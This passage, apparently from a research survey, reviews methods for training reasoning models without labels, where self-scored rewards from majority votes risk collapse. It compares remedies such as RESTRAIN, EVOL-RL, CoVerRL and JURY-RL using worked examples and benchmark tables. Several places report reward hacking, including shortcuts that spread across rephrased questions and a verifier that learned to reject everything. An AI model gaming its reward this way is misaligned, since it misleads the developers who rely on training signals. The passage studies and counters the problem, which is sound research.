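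The experiments on collapse cover a narrow range of models, problems and training lengths. The comparison of five rewards used one model with 1.7 billion parameters and one collection of mathematics problems. The comparison of model families covered 11 models with at most 8 billion parameters each, and the largest model that Shafayat and colleagues tested had 14 billion. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with rewards based on ground-truth labels, about ten times as many steps as in the most stable run by He and colleagues.

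In the reported experiments, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did not collapse, and a KL penalty prevented collapse when self-certainty was the reward. These runs might have collapsed with longer training, but so might any run that ends while still stable.

Several 2026 experiments with repeated rounds of self-training did not end in collapse:

- *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that pseudo-labels became more accurate over three rounds. R-Zero also improved for three rounds, so this is too short to show lasting stability.
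- *MM-Zero* (2026) trained models that process images and text, and the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model was still rising after five rounds, at 56.6%.
- *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained models to search for information and found little or no further gain after the early rounds, which is a plateau.

Rounds differ in length between methods, so these results can't be compared directly with a run of 1,000 steps, but they do show that decline isn't inevitable. In October 2026, Wilson and colleagues described the question of when training without labels works as unsettled. The evidence supports the more limited claim that small models usually collapse if they train for long enough on many hard questions and the reward depends only on their own votes or certainty.

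### Continuing streams of questions

If so, collapse is still a risk when a model learns from an endless stream of questions. The stable runs mostly reused a few dozen questions until the updates stopped. In a stream, new questions keep arriving, so the model never becomes consistent on all of them, and any shared bias can keep growing. The DAPO run by Shafayat and colleagues was effectively a short stream, because accuracy began to fall while every problem was still new.

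*RemoteZero* (2026) provides some evidence that fresh data can help. It trained a model on geospatial reasoning without labels, using a verifier to score answers. Over six rounds on fixed data, test accuracy rose from 63.2% to 71.3% and began to level off. When the amount of data doubled at each stage, accuracy kept improving. But the data pool was finite and covered a single kind of task.

A developer could also avoid a continuous run by training a fresh copy of the model on each small set of questions, then discarding it. This would stay close to the conditions in which training has been stable, but it would give up the main attraction of a stream, because nothing the model learned from one set would carry over to the next.

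## Ways to catch wrong rewards

Stopping early and training on a few easy questions avoid collapse by limiting how much a model can learn. Several groups have instead tried to find or weaken wrong rewards so that training can continue. Their methods differ mainly in what they add to the model's own votes. Some use only the votes but treat them more cautiously, while others add a rephrased question, a trained verifier, a formal proof or a computer program.

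The earlier group of eight responses is a useful test. Four have the answer 60, three have the correct answer, 72, and one has 48. A majority vote therefore gives the responses with 60 an advantage of +1.00 and those with 72 an advantage of −1.00.

### Caution without new information

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, change majority voting in three ways:

1. Every answer in the group serves as a pseudo-label in turn. The method computes a GRPO update for each and adds them up, with more weight on frequent answers.
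2. If no answer appears at least three times in 16 responses, every response gets an advantage of −1.
3. A fixed weight scales each question's update. It is higher if the starting model's answers to that question agreed more.

If the weights in the first step equalled the answers' shares of the vote, the example would produce advantages of +0.16 for 60, −0.06 for 72 and −0.46 for 48. The wrong majority answer still gains, but the correct answer loses very little. (The actual method passes the shares through a bell-shaped curve, which has an adjustable width.)

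Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems. The model averaged 42.2% on six benchmarks when trained with majority votes, 51.0% with RESTRAIN and 51.4% with gold labels. The near-tie between RESTRAIN and gold labels depends on MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test of science and mathematics, where the model scored 80.9% with RESTRAIN and 73.7% with gold labels. On the four mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 40.0% with majority votes, 46.1% with RESTRAIN and 49.0% with gold labels, so RESTRAIN closed about two thirds of the gap between majority votes and gold labels. An 8-billion-parameter model derived from Llama averaged 30.6% on the six benchmarks with majority votes, 35.8% with RESTRAIN and 39.6% with gold labels.

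These results depend on precise settings. Lowering the threshold in the second step from three votes to two reduced the average from 51.0% to 42.5%, and raising it to five reduced the average to 43.0%. Halving the width of the curve gave 42.2%, and doubling it gave 37.0%. RESTRAIN's rewards don't use gold labels, but a developer would need some to find settings that work.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCRL, which gives the most frequent answer a positive label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, no answer gets a positive label. An answer gets a negative label if it has less than 12.5% of the votes and its responses have at least average entropy for the question.

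In the example, 60 leads 72 by exactly 12.5 percentage points, so SCRL doesn't give it a positive label. The answer 48 has exactly 12.5% of the votes, so it doesn't get a negative label either. But the reward also includes a small term that favours low-entropy answers. When no answer has a label, only this term remains, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can scale it up into full-sized advantages. SCRL then trains the model to be more certain instead of skipping the question.

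With 32 responses per vote, SCRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five benchmarks to 49.3%, from 41.6% with plain voting. Most of the gain came from Minerva, a set of technical problems on which SCRL reached 41.6%, while plain voting peaked at 14.5% and then declined. Without Minerva, the averages were 51.2% with SCRL and 48.4% with plain voting. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored lower on Minerva with SCRL (29.5%) than with plain voting (31.6%). Yan and colleagues think the model's answers were so scattered that SCRL withheld too many positive labels. They did not compare SCRL with gold labels.

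### A second view from the same model

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues have the model answer a question and a rephrased version of it, then use the majority answer to each as the pseudo-label for the other. If most responses to the rephrased version of the example reached 72, the original responses would get the same rewards as with gold labels. Another version of the method takes pseudo-labels from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes more slowly than the policy. A combined version, which *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) uses as a baseline, requires consistent answers across rephrased questions and also uses a slowly changing teacher.

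Zhang and colleagues report that their rephrasing method gains an average of 3.31% over other self-rewarding methods, and 7.49% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They also report that it matches or beats training on gold labels in several cases. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results for the method across three models and nine benchmarks. Rephrasing beat majority voting by 2.1 points on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but scored slightly below it on Qwen2.5-7B and the same Llama model. Chen, Fu and colleagues think rephrasing usually delays reward hacking without preventing it, because a shortcut can spread to both versions of a question.

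*Beyond Majority Voting: Self-Reflective Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, by Wu, Tan and colleagues, describes a method that looks for correct answers among the minority. It picks one response for each distinct answer and summarises it. The model then compares the summaries and chooses the most plausible. In the example, it would compare one summary each for 60, 72 and 48, without counting the four votes for 60.

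This can work only if the model has a generation–verification gap, meaning it is better at checking answers than at generating them. On AIME 2024, the method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points more than majority voting achieved.

### A reward for variety

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, try to keep correct minority answers from disappearing. Their method, EVOL-RL, rewards unusual reasoning. A separate model converts each response's reasoning into a list of numbers, so that software can measure how similar two responses are. The novelty of response i is

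uᵢ = 1 − (half its average similarity to responses on the same side of the vote + half its similarity to the closest response in the whole group).

The method rescales novelty to run from 0 to 1 on each side of the vote. The reward is then

- 0.5 + 0.5 × novelty for a response with the majority answer
- −1 + 0.5 × novelty for any other response.

Every majority response therefore earns more than every minority response. In the example, the vote still rewards 60 over 72, but the most unusual argument for 72 receives a smaller penalty than the other arguments for 72. EVOL-RL also adds an entropy bonus and lets the probabilities of highly rewarded responses rise further in each update.

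The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on three sets of questions. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@16 in percent.

| Training questions | AIME 2024, vote | AIME 2024, EVOL-RL | AIME 2025, vote | AIME 2025, EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH training set | 12.1 / 23.2 | 20.7 / 47.6 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 17.5 / 39.9 |
| MATH-500 | 10.0 / 28.0 | 19.0 / 43.2 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 16.1 / 41.9 |
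| AIME 2024 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 20.6 / 40.9 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 17.1 / 42.0 |

Before training, the model scored 10.0 pass@1 and 32.4 pass@16 on AIME 2024, and 5.5 and 30.0 on AIME 2025. After majority-vote training on AIME 2024, its pass@1 and pass@16 on that test were equal. It solved the same five of the 30 problems on every attempt and none of the others in 16 attempts.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one response was correct when the majority answer was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with plain voting and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. Correct answers were therefore still available, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong majority may never be overturned.

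EVOL-RL's gains may not come mainly from correcting votes. Adding its three components to training with gold labels raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 by 8.5 points, close to its 8.6-point advantage over plain voting in the first row of the table. More varied responses evidently help even when every reward is correct.

### A verifier trained alongside the solver

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, train one model to both solve problems and check solutions:

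1. The model answers a question 32 times, and a vote picks the pseudo-label.
2. The model checks up to eight of the responses that gave the majority answer.
3. If half or more of these checks find an error, the method drops the question.
4. Otherwise, the model also checks a response with the rarest answer. Training rewards it for accepting the majority answer and rejecting the rare one.
5. Whenever a check reports an error, the model revises the solution and earns a reward if it reaches the majority answer.

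The verifier's labels come from the same votes it is supposed to correct. This can still work if most votes are right, because the verifier may learn what good reasoning looks like and recognise bad reasoning behind a popular answer. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of wrong answers it caught rose from about 22% to nearly 50% during training, while it rejected only about 5% of correct ones.

Label accuracy reached about 90%, compared with 70% for plain voting. If these figures cover only the questions that passed the filter, the votes themselves must also have improved, because filtering can't explain the whole difference. A verifier that rejects half of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones would raise label accuracy from 70% to only about 82%.

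The table shows average accuracy in percent on three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA. Pan and colleagues did not include a run with gold labels.

| Model | Majority vote | CoVerRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, after self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.1 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.0 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

CoVerRL also set a looser limit than the plain-vote runs on how much probabilities could rise per update. With the tighter limit, its first-attempt average on Qwen3-1.7B-Base was about 34.4%, only 1.3 points above voting. But plain voting collapsed with the looser limit, so the ability to train with it may be one of CoVerRL's benefits.

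The design is also fragile. In a variant that used PPO instead of GRPO and didn't have equal numbers of positive and negative checks, the verifier learned to reject everything and accuracy fell almost to zero. When the verifier had to answer without extended reasoning, it gave only a verdict and its checks became less accurate.

### Formal proofs

JURY-RL, a method by Chen and colleagues, takes the model's most frequent answer to a question and uses a formal proof to decide whether to reward it. An automatic pipeline translates the question and that answer into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If the software finds a proof, responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Checking only one answer per question limits the computation needed.

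If no proof turns up, the answer may be wrong, or the translation or the search may have failed. The method then uses the following rewards, which add up to zero:

- −cα + cα² for each response with the unproved majority answer
- α × (z − average z) + cα² for each other response.

Here α is the majority answer's share of all responses, and c is 0.01. For a minority response, z is the share of the other minority responses that agree with it. The average is over all minority responses.

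In the example, z is 2/3 for each 72 and 0 for 48. After GRPO's rescaling, the advantages are +0.84 for 72, −2.42 for 48 and −0.02 for 60. The correct answer, 72, gets a positive advantage, but almost the whole penalty falls on the rare answer, 48, instead of the unproved majority answer, 60. If there were five 60s and three 72s, the z terms would cancel, and the advantages would be the same as with gold labels.

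Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems. The table shows average scores in percent on nine benchmarks, including programming and general knowledge. The columns "0 if unproved" and "vote if unproved" show the scores after training with zero rewards or the ordinary vote in place of the special rewards.

| Model | Majority vote | 0 if unproved | Vote if unproved | JURY-RL | Gold labels |
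|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 33.5 | 28.3 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.2 | 34.2 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL did as well as training on gold labels and beat majority voting by 0.9 to 2.8 points. But the "vote if unproved" variant rewards the majority answer whether or not a proof exists, so according to the formula it is identical to majority voting. Yet it scored 4.4 points lower than majority voting on one Qwen model and 7.3 lower on the other. Chen and colleagues attribute this to rewarding unverified answers, but ordinary voting does that too. Unless the software differed in a way the paper doesn't describe, separate runs of the same method can vary by more than JURY-RL's whole advantage over voting.

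The proof check also makes mistakes. On the training set, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. It accepted 88.0% of the correct answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. Lean itself is reliable, but a proof of a mistranslated question doesn't show that the answer to the original question is right.

### Running code

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) checks answers by running code. A small verifier model turns each response's calculations into a Python program. If the program's output matches the response's final answer, the response gets five votes instead of one. In the example, 72 would beat 60 by seven votes to four if just one response answering 72 were verified. Among 64 responses, 11 verified ones can outvote the 53 unverified.

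On AIME 2024, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 15.8% with plain voting to 20.8%. The gains on AMC and MATH-500 were only 2.0 and 1.6 points. The verifier classified about 73% of this model's responses correctly, so discarding every unverified response worked less well than giving verified ones extra votes. When the model verified its own responses, it scored only 16.7% on AIME, but two other models did nearly as well with self-verification as with the external verifier.

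The effect was larger on logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A program called a solver can check such puzzles reliably. Accuracy started at 52.1%. It fell to 48.6% with plain voting but rose to 78.5% with solver checks. Liao and colleagues did not compare their method with gold labels on any of these tasks.

### Unlabelled text as a check

Ordinary text can also provide an outside check. The software hides the end of a passage, and the model reasons about what comes next and gets a reward if its prediction matches the original. This needs no labels, and because the reward doesn't depend on how the model rates its own answer, it is external in He and colleagues' sense.

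A solved textbook problem could work well as a check on rewards, because its ending contains the answer. But a passage often has several reasonable continuations, and requiring an exact match would reward only the author's. It would also reward any errors in the text, such as popular misconceptions.

### A misconception in every response

The hardest case for these methods is a question the model gets wrong the same way every time. For example, all eight responses to the earlier bat-and-ball problem (the two cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball) might give the ball's price as 10 cents instead of 5.

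| Method | Can it detect the error? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| RESTRAIN and SCRL | No | Agreement is complete, so neither method has a reason for caution |
| Co-rewarding | Only if rephrasing breaks the misconception | A different majority answer to the new version would expose the conflict |
| Self-Reflective TTRL | No | There is only one candidate to choose |
| EVOL-RL | No | It rewards the most unusual arguments for 10 cents |
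| CoVerRL | Sometimes | The verifier may notice that 10 cents and $1.10 add up to $1.20 |
| JURY-RL | Yes, if the translation is right | No valid proof exists, and all rewards are 0 |
| Code verification | Sometimes, but the label stays the same | 10 cents wins the vote even without verified responses |
| Text prediction | Only if the text contains the correct answer | All predictions are wrong and get 0 |

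CoVerRL can also make this case worse. If five of the eight checks accept the answer, the question stays in training, and the verifier earns rewards for accepting the error. Code verification can also confirm the wrong answer, because a program that follows the response's reasoning may compute 1.10 − 1.00 and print 0.10. The proof check is stronger here because it starts from the conditions in the question.

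Detecting the error does not correct it, and even gold labels would produce no update in this case, because all eight answers would get the same reward. The model can learn the right answer only if it eventually samples that answer, which training on other questions may make more likely.

An accurate check is most useful just before the model's responses become unanimous. If seven responses give 10 cents and one gives the correct answer, 5 cents, a majority vote assigns the correct response an advantage of −2.65, while gold labels assign it +2.65.

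### When an outside check replaces self-scoring

A model is no longer scoring itself when the result of an outside check determines the reward, regardless of which answer the model favors. JURY-RL meets this standard when it finds a proof, because the model's votes then decide only which answer to check. Otherwise, the rewards again depend on how the model's answers are distributed.

Code verification is a more limited check, because the label still comes from the model's votes and the program only changes how much each vote counts. CoVerRL is still entirely self-scored, since the model produces both the verdicts and the labels used to train the verifier.

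Replacing self-scoring in this way also brings back the limits of external rewards, since proofs and programs don't help a model judge an essay.

### What a few gold labels add

A small labelled sample can reveal errors that voting would not show. If a model is confidently wrong on 5% of questions, 59 randomly chosen labelled questions have a 95% chance of including at least one that it gets wrong. The 174 labelled problems that Shafayat and colleagues used to choose a stopping point would measure an accuracy of 70% to within about 7 points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but not to choose between two methods that differ by 2 points. The labelled questions also have to stay out of training, or the model may learn their answers.

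Adding gold rewards to the training itself has had mixed results. In Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments with step rewards, gold rewards on 10% of the questions did not reliably prevent hacking. The rewards on the other 90% could still push the model in the same wrong direction, and a few correct rewards may be too weak to offset that. Zhao and colleagues had more success with certainty rewards followed by gold labels, but that required labels for the entire training set.

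Labels may be more useful for training a judge, which can then score any number of new responses. Fan and colleagues greatly improved their judge with 3,200 labelled solutions. But a trained judge's errors become part of the reward, so developers would still need a separate labelled sample to check the judge.

### How long the remedies have lasted

No experiment has yet run long enough to show that a remedy prevents collapse. CoVerRL's two passes through the MATH training set take roughly 230 steps, and the EVOL-RL run in which Zhou and colleagues tracked correct minority answers lasted 180. But with carefully chosen settings, plain majority voting lasted about 1,000 steps in work by He and colleagues. Many of the SCRL and code-verification experiments reused a few dozen questions, and plain voting is often stable on sets that small.

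RESTRAIN has the strongest evidence. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, training with plain voting collapsed after about 50 steps, while RESTRAIN was still improving after 1,500. A version without the fixed question weights also seemed to train successfully for about 1,500 steps, but then its accuracy dropped sharply.
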